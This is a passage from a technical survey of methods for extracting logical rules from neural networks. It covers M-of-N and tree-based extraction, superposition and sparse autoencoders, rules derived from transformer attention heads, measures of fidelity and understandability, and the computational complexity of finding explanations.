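Mayer-Eichberger (2006) writes in *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks* that the method loses both soundness and completeness on arbitrary networks. The published abstracts, however, state that it remains sound. Garcez and colleagues reported very high fidelity on standard examples and real-world problems, so the gaps may often be small in practice.

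### ReLU and GELU units

Most current networks use units whose output doesn't level off at 1. A ReLU, for example, has a clear off state, zero, but no single on state. If the example unit were a ReLU, its activation would be 2 when exactly three conditions hold and 6 when all four do. A rule that records only "A is on" omits this threefold difference in the signal to the next layer.

The GELU, common in language models, doesn't have a clear off state. It multiplies the net input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input. A net input of 2 gives an activation of 1.95, while −2 gives −0.05 and −1 gives −0.16. A unit's positive and negative activations can also both carry information, as with the quotation-mark unit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model.

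Some recent methods choose a separate cut-off for each unit. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) first finds the units that contribute most to a class, measured by the average product of activation and weight. It then searches each unit's range of activations for the best cut-off and treats the unit as true above it. For the ReLU version of the example unit, a cut-off of 4 would separate the case where all four conditions hold from the cases where only three do.

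This is more flexible than using one half for every unit, but it still replaces a range of activations with two values, so the same kind of error can occur as with B and C at 0.7. Keeping the exact linear function for each pattern of active ReLUs avoids the error, but Preto and Finger (2025) point out that such a description can be exponentially larger than the network.

### Networks built from switches

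The on-off assumption is exactly true if each unit uses a step function, which jumps from off to on at the threshold. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler showed that trying every input to such a network yields an exact set of rules. Mayer-Eichberger avoided this exhaustive search by finding the smallest sets of inputs that turn each unit on or keep it off. He then combined these sets layer by layer, removing redundant rules.

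Exact rules can still be hard to read. One of Mayer-Eichberger's examples has three inputs, p, q and r, and an output that is on unless all three are equal. Testing every input produces six rules with three antecedents each, but three shorter rules are enough:

- If r and not p, then on.
- If q and not r, then on.
- If p and not q, then on.

Reversing each pair, to "p and not r", "r and not q" and "q and not p", works equally well, so there is no single shortest explanation. Lehmann and colleagues proved that a unique shortest set always exists if the network can be described without negation, but showed that this is not generally true when negation is allowed.

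AIhub's *tell explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) notes that step functions also cause problems for gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps that lower the error. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output. TELL, the method the article describes, uses a sigmoid instead, which makes training possible but brings back intermediate activations.

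Hidden units in binarized networks act as on-off switches because their activations are always −1 or +1. Their weights are usually limited to the same two values. During training, the program stores ordinary numeric weights in the background and calculates corrections as if the step function had a slope. In the finished network, each unit is exactly an M-of-N rule, so there is no need to cluster weights or round activations. But a unit with 1,000 inputs may become a rule such as "at least 520 of these 1,000 conditions are true", which is practically unreadable.

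Logic-gate networks go further by making each unit a logical function of two inputs. There are 16 such functions, including "and", "or" and "either but not both". During training, each unit computes a weighted mixture of them, and afterwards it keeps only the one with the largest weight. Each unit in the finished network is easy to understand by itself, but a long chain of them may not be. Replacing the mixtures with single gates can also change the network's answers, so rules that exactly describe the finished network may not describe the network before the replacement.

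Other designs use "and" and "or" units with many inputs. According to *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), Cingillioglu and Russo created such units in 2021 by constraining the thresholds of ordinary units. With N inputs of −1 or +1 and equal weights of w, a threshold of (N − 1)w gives "and", while −(N − 1)w gives "or". The 2025 paper's networks use one weight for either an input or its negation, where an earlier design needed two. They also allow for relevant facts that are missing from the data.

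## Does each hidden unit stand for one concept?

If each of a hidden unit's inputs is either true or false, a rule can always describe when the unit turns on, because only a finite number of input combinations exist. But the rule means something to a reader only if the combinations that turn the unit on have something in common that people recognize.

Suppose a network has to keep track of two concepts, "mammal" and "lives in water", each 1 when true and 0 when false. It could give each concept its own hidden unit. It could also store their sum in one unit and their difference in another:

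| Animal | Mammal | Lives in water | Unit 1 (sum) | Unit 2 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dolphin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second arrangement loses no information. A unit in the next layer can recover "mammal" with weights of ½ and ½, or "lives in water" with weights of ½ and −½. But the two hidden units have these rules:

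- Unit 1 is above zero if the animal is a mammal or lives in water.
- Unit 2 is above zero if the animal is a mammal and does not live in water.

Both rules are correct, but each includes both concepts, so someone who reads the network one unit at a time won't find either concept by itself. In practice the rules would be even harder to interpret, because they would list inputs such as fur and fins instead of the two concepts.

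### Units that start with a meaning

KBANN, which builds a network from rules, gives most hidden units a meaning before training. M-of-N extraction assumes that training leaves those meanings largely intact. Towell and Shavlik reported that the meanings were usually quite stable in the trained networks they examined. Their earlier paper with Craven also described the assumption as consistent with observation. Neither paper reports how many units kept their meanings or how the researchers judged this.

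The published promoter rules allow a rough check. The network started with four rules for the region around 35 positions before the start of transcription. One of the four rules extracted after training names exactly the same five nucleotides as one of the originals, so a biologist would still recognize what the unit detects. The starting rules also required a suitable conformation, a twist in the DNA that lines up the two binding sites, but the trained network ignored this condition. A unit can therefore keep its name after the network stops using it. Towell and Shavlik treated the loss of this condition as a finding about biology, since it suggested that nucleotides outside the two binding regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis implies.

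They also acknowledged a reason for doubt from Sutton's (1986) *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*. Backpropagation scales the corrections to a hidden unit by its outgoing weights, so it changes some units much faster than others. In Sutton's example, three hidden units feed an output unit through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, changing the third unit's incoming weights has 10 times the effect of changing the second's and 100 times the effect of changing the first's. If the network has to learn something new, training mostly changes the third unit, which is already useful, and barely changes the first. Sutton argued that the opposite would be better, because an unused unit can change without harming performance.

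The same reasoning applies to KBANN. Suppose a named unit has an outgoing weight of 4 and an activation of 0.88, while a spare unit has an outgoing weight of 0.1 and an activation of 0.5. Their sigmoid slopes are about 0.105 and 0.25. Multiplying each slope by the outgoing weight gives 0.42 for the named unit and 0.025 for the spare one, so training changes the named unit about 17 times as fast.

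This need not destroy the unit's meaning. A change of 0.5 turns a weight of 4 into 3.5 or 4.5, which may not change the rule. That could explain why Towell and Shavlik saw so little drift. Sutton was concerned with slow learning and interference between old and new patterns, and did not study networks built from rules.

A unit's meaning is most likely to change in training when the starting rules lack a term the task requires. Suppose the rules for classifying animals include "lives in water" but not "fish", and the correct answers depend on whether the animal is a fish. Training may adjust the "lives in water" unit until it stays off for dolphins, which makes its name misleading. Towell and Shavlik found that missing terms often led to large shifts in meaning, and suggested that the program at least flag the affected rules for review.

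Spare hidden units can hold the missing concepts instead, and the ones that Towell and colleagues added to their splice-junction network were interpretable. One unit's rule listed C, A and G in the last three positions before a boundary. The rule was readable because every antecedent was a particular nucleotide in a known position. The added units' rules also only supplied extra evidence for conclusions that the named units already represented.

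### Concepts spread over several units

Most networks start with random weights, so their hidden units have no initial meanings for training to preserve. Thrun argued that when such a network learns a distributed representation, its individual hidden units "typically do not represent clear, logical entities". The sum and difference units are a small example, since each helps to represent both concepts.

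Thrun had two objections to requiring that networks be designed for rule extraction. The requirement would exclude most existing networks, whose designers had hardly considered rule extraction. It would also discourage distributed representations, which researchers often credited with helping networks handle new cases. The second objection is less convincing for the DNA problems, where Towell and Shavlik's networks with named units classified new examples better than classifiers that learned from examples alone. But those networks also used textbook rules, which most problems lack.

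Craven also pointed out that a trained network often uses many hidden units to represent a smaller number of derived features, the higher-level properties that it calculates from its inputs. He credited this observation to Weigend, who had written *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* (1993). Suppose one hidden unit turns on when at least one of the inputs B, C and D is true, a second when at least two are true, and a third when all three are true. An M-of-N rule describes each unit perfectly, but a reader given the three extracted rules still has to notice that the units together represent a single feature, the number of these inputs that are true.

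Thrun and Craven were mostly describing ordinary networks, not ones built from rules. They gave good reasons to expect units without a clear meaning in ordinary networks, but did not count how many there are.

### More features than units

Language models have a different problem, because they appear to represent far more features than they have units. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call this superposition in their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. It makes individual units polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

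Two units can hold three features if each feature has its own direction. Let the first feature set the units to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, their values add up. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the units' values by that feature's own pair of values, adds the two products and replaces any negative result with zero:

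| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is present, weak when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to use superposition when each feature is rarely present.

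A rule for one of these units is even less informative than a rule for the sum or difference unit. Unit 2 is positive for the second feature and negative for the third, which may be unrelated. Better rules for single units would not help, because the features are directions in activation space rather than single units.

### Features learned from activations

Researchers now try to find these directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of features from another network's activations. If x is the list of activations at some point in the network, the autoencoder approximates it as

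x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and fⱼ is its strength, which is zero or positive. Training minimizes the error in reproducing x, plus a penalty for using many features at once. For the animal network, a good dictionary would contain "mammal" as (1, 1) and "lives in water" as (1, −1). A dolphin has both features, so its activations are (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), as in the table.

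A dictionary shows which inputs activate each feature, but somebody still has to work out what the feature means, usually by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) criticized this practice as subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate. They returned to the older idea of extracting rules from weights, but wrote the rules in terms of learned features instead of units.

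### Rules over learned features

They studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. At each position in a text, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies a mixture of information in those proportions. Friedman and colleagues broke this calculation down into two scores:

- The attention score of a pair of features measures how strongly a feature at the current position, the query, draws attention to a feature at an earlier position, the key.
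- The value score of a key feature measures how much it raises or lowers a given output feature once the head attends to it.

Both scores come directly from the head's weights and the directions of the features. If d_q and d_k are the directions of the query and key, u is the direction used to detect the output feature, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices, then

attention score = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

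value score = (W_V d_k) · u

They lead to three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** require one feature earlier in the text and another at the current position. One output feature is active when "If" appears earlier and the current word is "then".
- **Absence rules** require that something does not appear. Another feature is active at "com" after "://", which normally marks a web address, but not if "twitter" is also in the text.
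- **Counting rules** depend on how often something appears. A third feature tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times.

These rules resemble those of the 1990s. A skip-gram rule is a conjunction, an absence rule has a negated antecedent, and a counting rule is like an M-of-N rule that can also count repetitions of the same word.

Absence rules arise because the attention weights must add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the total attention score. Suppose a key has a score of 2, a distracting word has a score of 3, and nothing else receives attention. Without the distracting word, the key receives all the attention. With one copy of it, the key receives 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, and with two copies, 16%. In the web-address example, "twitter" has a value score of only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so it hardly lowers the feature directly. Its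 attention score is higher than that of "://" (0.097 against 0.079), so it probably lowers the feature mainly by drawing attention away.

### How the extraction worked

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every head, with 2,048 output features each, and used an existing dictionary of 24,576 features for the heads' inputs. This allows about 604 million pairs of key and query features for each output feature. To narrow them down, the program took these steps:

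1. Choose the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, choose the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying their two scores or by using a small set of texts to estimate how much each pair affects the output feature.
4. Keep the top pairs and predict that the output feature is active whenever at least one of them matches the text.

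The test covered 100 randomly chosen features per head. For each feature, the rules had to distinguish the texts that activated it most strongly from random texts that did not activate it. Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Ranking pairs by their estimated effect caught more of the active cases with fewer rules, but produced more false alarms. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules matched them less closely.

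Some descriptions had far fewer than 100 rules. A single pair, "If" and "then", explained most of the behavior of the feature in the first example. Another feature, active in texts about cars, needed a longer list, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "seat". That list was still easy to follow because its rules did not interact.

Friedman and colleagues found that absence rules were common, but their figures vary. They report distractors for over a fourth of first-layer features in one place, over a third in another, and elsewhere for a majority of skip-gram features. Distractors appeared in only 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule. To check that distractors had a real effect, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that activated first-layer features. Average activation fell as the number of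 copies rose.

This finding also shows a weakness in the usual way of interpreting features, which is to read the texts that activate them most strongly. Nothing suppresses the feature in those texts, so a person who reads only them would conclude that the web-address feature covers all web addresses and miss the exception. Interpreting units this way would have the same weakness.

### Where the feature rules fall short

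The test was fairly easy because random texts seldom resemble the ones that activate a feature, so it included few cases in which a rule was likely to raise a false alarm. It also measured only whether a feature was active, not how active it was. The evidence for counting rules consists of a few examples.

The rules leave out part of the calculation. They assume that one feature at each position decides the outcome, although attention depends on all the features present, including those that mark position. They also assume that the feature that attracts attention is the one that affects the output. A head that always attends to the previous word and responds if it is an adjective would violate the second assumption, because it chooses the word by position but its output depends on whether the word is an adjective.

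The rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where each input stands for a particular word or piece of a word. In later layers, the inputs are features that also need descriptions, and the method can describe them using earlier rules only if it ignores the layers between the attention heads. The output features have no formal description in any layer. So although a rule can give the exact conditions under which a feature is active, a person still has to judge what the feature means. A complete set for GPT-2 small would also require about 29 million rules, assuming 100 for each of 2,048 features in all 144 heads.

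The features may also not be the right pieces to describe. "Web addresses except those with 'twitter'" is an odd concept, and Friedman and colleagues compare it to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one natural concept among several features. They suggest learning the input and output features together and favoring features that produce short rules.

### Concepts and their positions

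*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem. If a network represented a sentence just by adding up the features of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical representations. A dictionary could contain separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need a feature for every combination of word and position.

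They propose that networks instead combine a vector for each element, such as "cats", with a vector for its role, such as "subject". The combination is a table of products in which every number in the first vector multiplies every number in the second. The network's activations are then

activations = W × (sum of the tables for all the elements) + b

where W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the result. A simple case shows why this structure is hard to see in single units. If A, B and C stand for 1, 2 and 3, two units could represent the pair CA as (3, 1) and AC as (1, 3), with one unit for each position. If W replaces these numbers with their sum and difference, the pairs become (4, 2) and (4, −2). The order is still there, but neither unit represents one letter.

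To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues chose the elements and roles, then trained a model of this form to reproduce a network's activations. They replaced the real activations with the model's output and checked whether the network still gave the same answers. The answers remained largely unchanged in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven language models. They also edited the structure by moving "clever" from the subject to the object in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The language model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

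The formula also worked for some combinations missing from the data used to train it, such as "scientist" as a subject when the word had appeared there only in other roles. This is evidence that the network does not use a separate feature for every combination. But the researchers had to supply the elements and roles, so the method tests a proposed set of concepts rather than discovering one. It also describes only how a network stores a sentence, not the rules by which later layers use it.

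## Were the extracted rules faithful and short?

In the 1990s, rules extracted by the better methods usually gave the same answer as the network on about 90% of cases or more in real data. The rules were less consistently short, and researchers rarely tested whether people could understand them.

### M-of-N rules and subset search on DNA

Towell and Shavlik compared MOFN, their M-of-N method, with SUBSET on the promoter and splice-junction problems. They used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and, for each part, trains a network on the other nine and tests it on that part. They repeated this ten times, so the results are averages over 100 networks per problem.

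They measured fidelity on the training examples:

| Data | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MOFN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MOFN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The promoter row for MOFN must contain an error, since 99% can't be an average of 98% and 10%. MOFN still did much better than SUBSET on both problems.

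On new promoter examples, MOFN's rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules and those from three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. On splice junctions, however, the rules that C4.5 learned directly from the data, without a network, were statistically as accurate as both MOFN's rules and the networks.

SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. Shortening the list made it less accurate, and a set of 36 SUBSET rules for promoters misclassified about 25% of the training examples.

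MOFN's rule sets had fewer rules than the textbook rules the networks started from, and about as many antecedents. But Towell and Shavlik counted the rules and antecedents before the final simplification step, which can increase the number of rules. MOFN's individual rules were also slightly longer than SUBSET's and contained more negated antecedents.

### Reading a promoter rule

One of MOFN's rules describes the binding region about ten positions before the start of transcription. It requires at least two of these nucleotides:

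- C at position −12
- A at position −11
- T at position −7

It also requires that none of these be present:

- A or G at position −12
- C, G or T at position −11
- C or G at position −7

Towell and Shavlik pointed out that a biologist could learn from the rule that a T at position −7 is strong evidence for the region, while a C or G there rules it out. The A at −11 is required, because the second list forbids every alternative. Of the 64 possible combinations at the three positions, the rule accepts only T-A-T, C-A-T and C-A-A.

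One of the original textbook rules accepted only T-A-T. Training therefore kept that pattern and added two variants, a specific claim that a biologist could check. However, in the first list the A is one of three options, so a reader has to combine the lists to see that it is essential.

### Why rules sometimes beat their network

On new splice-junction examples, MOFN's rules made slightly fewer errors than the networks they came from, although the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik had seen the same difference in earlier promoter experiments. They attributed it to overfitting in the networks, which extraction reduces by removing weak links that reflect accidental patterns in the training examples.

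Two results support this explanation. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting on promoters, the networks improved and the rules stayed about the same, so the rules' advantage vanished. The rules' accuracy also fell less than the networks' from training examples to new ones. Other researchers had reported similar gains from pruning networks.

Rules can beat a network only by disagreeing with it, so any gain in accuracy comes with a loss of fidelity.

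Imitating a network can also produce worse predictions than learning directly from the data. In the insurance example from *Faithful to What?*, the linear formula that imitated the network scored 0.67 on actual costs, while one fitted to those costs scored 0.78.

### Agreement on the network's mistakes

MOFN's high overall fidelity came almost entirely from cases that the network classified correctly. On promoters, the rules agreed with the network in 10% of the cases it got wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the rules gave the correct answer in the other 90%, so they could hardly explain the network's mistakes.

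These percentages are based on few cases. The splice-junction figures imply that a typical network misclassified roughly 3% of its 900 training examples, or about 30. The promoter networks had only about 95 training examples each, so they probably made only a few mistakes.

### One short rule for a whole network

Alexander and Mozer tested their weight templates on three real data sets. For promoters, they trained on 105 sequences and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for every sequence. For the other two, they used tenfold cross-validation. They reported accuracy on new cases but not fidelity. With two classes, though, the two accuracies limit what the fidelity could have been:

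| Data | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% | 81.8–93.4% |
| Congressional votes | 95.7% | 95.9% | 91.6–99.8% |
| Breast tumours | 95.8% | 95.2% | 91.0–99.4% |

For given accuracies, fidelity is higher when the network and the rules share more of their mistakes. Nearly equal accuracies on votes and tumours therefore don't prove that the rules reproduced the network's decisions.

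The single rule extracted for promoters requires at least five of 13 listed nucleotides. Five of the 13 belong to the sequence TTGACA from the biological literature. The rule is easy to apply, but its error rate is 12.4%, compared with 5.8% for the network.

The extracted rule also includes an A at positions −45 and −44. Both come from the textbook rules about the twist of the DNA, which Towell and Shavlik's network had learned to ignore. So different networks trained on the same problem can lead to different biological conclusions, and a biologist would need more than one extracted rule as evidence.

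The voting task is to predict a US representative's party. The most common rule used either the vote on freezing physicians' fees or at least five of six other votes. Craven left the physicians' fees vote out of his own experiments to make the problem harder, which suggests this data set was an easy test for a short rule.

### TREPAN on six problems

Craven tested TREPAN, which learns a decision tree from a network's answers, on six problems. He chose problems on which networks predicted better than ordinary decision trees, and measured both accuracy and fidelity on new cases:

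| Data | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Agreement where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | about 58% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | about 91% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | at least 55% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | about 59% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | at least 74% |
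| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | about 85% |

Craven did not report the last column, but it follows from his averages. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 10.9% of cases, and the network was 3.2 points more accurate. With two classes, this means the tree was right and the network wrong on (10.9 − 3.2) / 2, or about 3.9%, of all cases. The network was wrong on 9.4%, so the tree repeated about 59% of its mistakes. The averages give only a minimum for NETtalk, which has five classes, and the telephone data, which has three.

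TREPAN's trees therefore reproduced many of the networks' mistakes, especially on heart disease. This is better evidence of fidelity than the overall percentages.

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six problems, although the differences on promoters and votes were not statistically significant. On NETtalk, another program, which learned M-of-N trees directly from the data, was significantly more accurate than TREPAN, at 85.3%. Craven attributed this largely to the size limit he had set for TREPAN.

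TREPAN's trees had few tests, but an M-of-N test can list many features. For promoters, the trees averaged 11.7 tests, against 7.0 for C4.5's, and mentioned 105.5 feature values, 15 times as many as C4.5's. For protein-coding DNA, they were smaller than C4.5's by both counts, with 9.0 tests and 70.5 feature values against 153.3 of each.

### TREPAN and MOFN on the same networks

Craven also compared TREPAN directly with MOFN. He applied both methods to the same networks, which he had trained with soft weight-sharing:

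| Measure | NETtalk: MOFN | NETtalk: TREPAN | Promoters: MOFN | Promoters: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Number of rules | 17.5 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Antecedents, written as rules | 661.9 | 337.0 | 119.6 | 217.7 |
| Feature values mentioned | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

The difference in fidelity was statistically significant only on promoters. TREPAN's clearest advantage was size on NETtalk, where its trees mentioned about a ninth as many feature values. (Craven gives MOFN's NETtalk total as 661.9 in one place and 616.1 in another, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

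Converting the trees into rules makes them look much longer, because every rule repeats the tests on its path from the top of the tree. The same NETtalk trees mention 71.7 feature values but have 337 antecedents when written as rules. On promoters, TREPAN's output looks almost twice as long as the other method's when measured in antecedents, although the two are equal in feature values.

MOFN's fidelity on promoters was 89.3% in Craven's tests, well below the 99% that Towell and Shavlik found. But Craven tested on new cases instead of training examples, and he used a harder set of 468 sequences and networks that did not start from textbook rules. His averages imply that MOFN repeated about 53% of these networks' mistakes and TREPAN about 66%. Towell and Shavlik found that their M-of-N rules repeated 10%, so this share is not a fixed property of such rules.

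### What a fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity gives every disagreement the same weight, regardless of its importance. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree agreed with the network about the direction of change on only about 80% of the 216 test days, and adding more tests to the tree hardly helped. Yet simulated trading based on the tree produced almost the same pattern of profits and losses as trading based on the network. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny difference can reverse the predicted direction.

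Fidelity can also be high by chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* therefore includes a chance-corrected score, kappa, among its tests of whether a rule describes a model:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the rules and the network agree on 90% of cases. If each outputs "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8, just enough to pass that study's test. If each outputs "no" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44.

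Even with this correction, the rules and the network may agree only because both are often right. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the same problem in tests where a language model reads explanations and predicts another model's answers. The language model can score well by working out the correct answer and ignoring the explanation. Agreement could be high even when the prompt contained only the task description and the class names. One remedy is to hide the class names so that the language model has to rely on the explanation.

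Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that reasonable measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations of a single decision in opposite orders. Two of the measures they examine are sufficiency, which tests whether the inputs named in an explanation are enough to support the prediction by themselves, and comprehensiveness, which tests how far the prediction weakens without those inputs.

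Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose an output is on if P and Q are both true or if R and S are both true, and all four are true. Sufficiency favors the explanation "P and Q" over "P and R", because P and Q alone keep the output on and P and R alone do not. Comprehensiveness favors "P and R", because removing P and R turns the output off, while removing P and Q leaves it on because of R and S.

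Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Someone investigating a network's failures, for instance, needs rules that reproduce its mistakes. Such rules may still rely on different inputs from the network. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using open language models to explain closed ones, reports that two models can make matching predictions while differing in how much importance they give to each part of the input.

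### Are shorter rules easier to understand?

Towell and Shavlik called understandability ill-defined. They judged the length of their rules to be well within human limits, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how much information people can hold in mind. Craven also used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility, and cited psychological evidence that people prefer simple concepts. Neither study tested whether readers could use the extracted rules.

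*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) still uses the number of rules as a proxy for comprehensibility, but acknowledges that the application and the reader's expectations also matter.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, questioned the assumption that simpler rules are better. They quote Michael Pazzani, who observed in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments of rules from 390 people and found no general preference for shorter rules. In two of the four subject areas, people preferred longer ones.

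But this study measured plausibility, or how readily people accept a rule as an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases. A longer rule could be more convincing but harder to use.

Studies of how people use rules give some support to measuring length, but a count of antecedents doesn't capture the effects of rule structure or visual design. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), Huysmans and colleagues found that people tended to take longer over more complex rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than a chain of if-then-else rules. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) found that some visual design features strongly affected how efficiently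 people read rules but had little effect on accuracy.

There is also evidence that rules are easier to use than a network. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants made the same kind of decisions using a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as easier to use and interpret. These were ordinary trees and lists, so the result may not extend to MOFN's weighted sums.

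### Testing fidelity and understanding together

People can understand a set of rules perfectly and still misunderstand the network. In a study for *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree extracted from a game-playing network, then worked out which action the tree would choose. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's choice, so the study tested whether people could follow the tree. The tree also played better than the network, so the two can't always have chosen the same actions.

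In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the correctness of an explanation affects understanding. They showed 200 people graphs of artificial data, with highlighting meant to show which part a simulated AI had used to choose between two classes. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for another 20.

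Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but they did not get worse between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance.

These results give reason to doubt that a small difference in fidelity, such as 91.5% versus 92.1% on NETtalk, would matter to a reader. The comparison is imperfect because highlighted regions differ from rules, and 85% overlap is not equivalent to 85% fidelity. Some participants also predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. A test of understanding should therefore ask people to state the rule as well as predict the answers.

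## Why did extraction stall on larger networks?

For a long time researchers extracted rules mainly from small networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report, citing an earlier review, that most methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. In 2015, Zilke knew of no method that anyone had explicitly tested on a deep network. Part of the reason may be falling interest in neural networks, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest shrank the field after the 1990s, rather than the methods themselves.

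Researchers have also proposed four technical causes: the computation needed to search for rules, the growth of the rule set when a program combines rules from different layers, rule sets whose size depends on the number of units rather than the difficulty of the task, and inputs, such as pixels, that are not symbols. The best evidence on all four comes from later attempts to extract rules from deeper networks.

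### The cost of search

In subset search, each additional input can double the number of candidate rules for a unit. Faster programs cannot entirely remove this kind of difficulty. Golea (1996) proved in *On the complexity of rule-extraction from neural networks and network-querying* that finding the smallest set of conjunctive rules equivalent to a trained feedforward network is hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Finding the M-of-N rule that best matches a single unit is also hard, so working on one unit at a time does not avoid the problem.

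In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) considered the narrower problem of finding the shortest sufficient reason for one answer. This is the smallest set of a case's input values that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are. Those values are the conditions of the shortest valid conjunctive rule that covers the case.

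The task is easy for a single unit with binary inputs. A program sorts the conditions that favor the answer by the size of their weights and adds them one at a time, largest first, until the answer is certain. For the example unit with B, C and D true and E false, the program stops after adding three conditions.

For a network with hidden layers, even checking that a proposed set is sufficient is hard, because the program may have to test every combination of values for the remaining inputs. Barceló and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP in which checking a proposed answer can itself be a hard problem.

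*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem becomes even harder when a reason only has to hold with high probability instead of always. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set of inputs reasonably close in size to the smallest. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines the search for one set of inputs that settles the answer in every case. In multilayer networks, this is easier than explaining a single case, though still hard. For a single unit, it is harder than explaining a single case.

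All these theorems concern the worst case, and most concern the smallest possible answer. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to describe, and they do not rule out programs that produce a good approximation.

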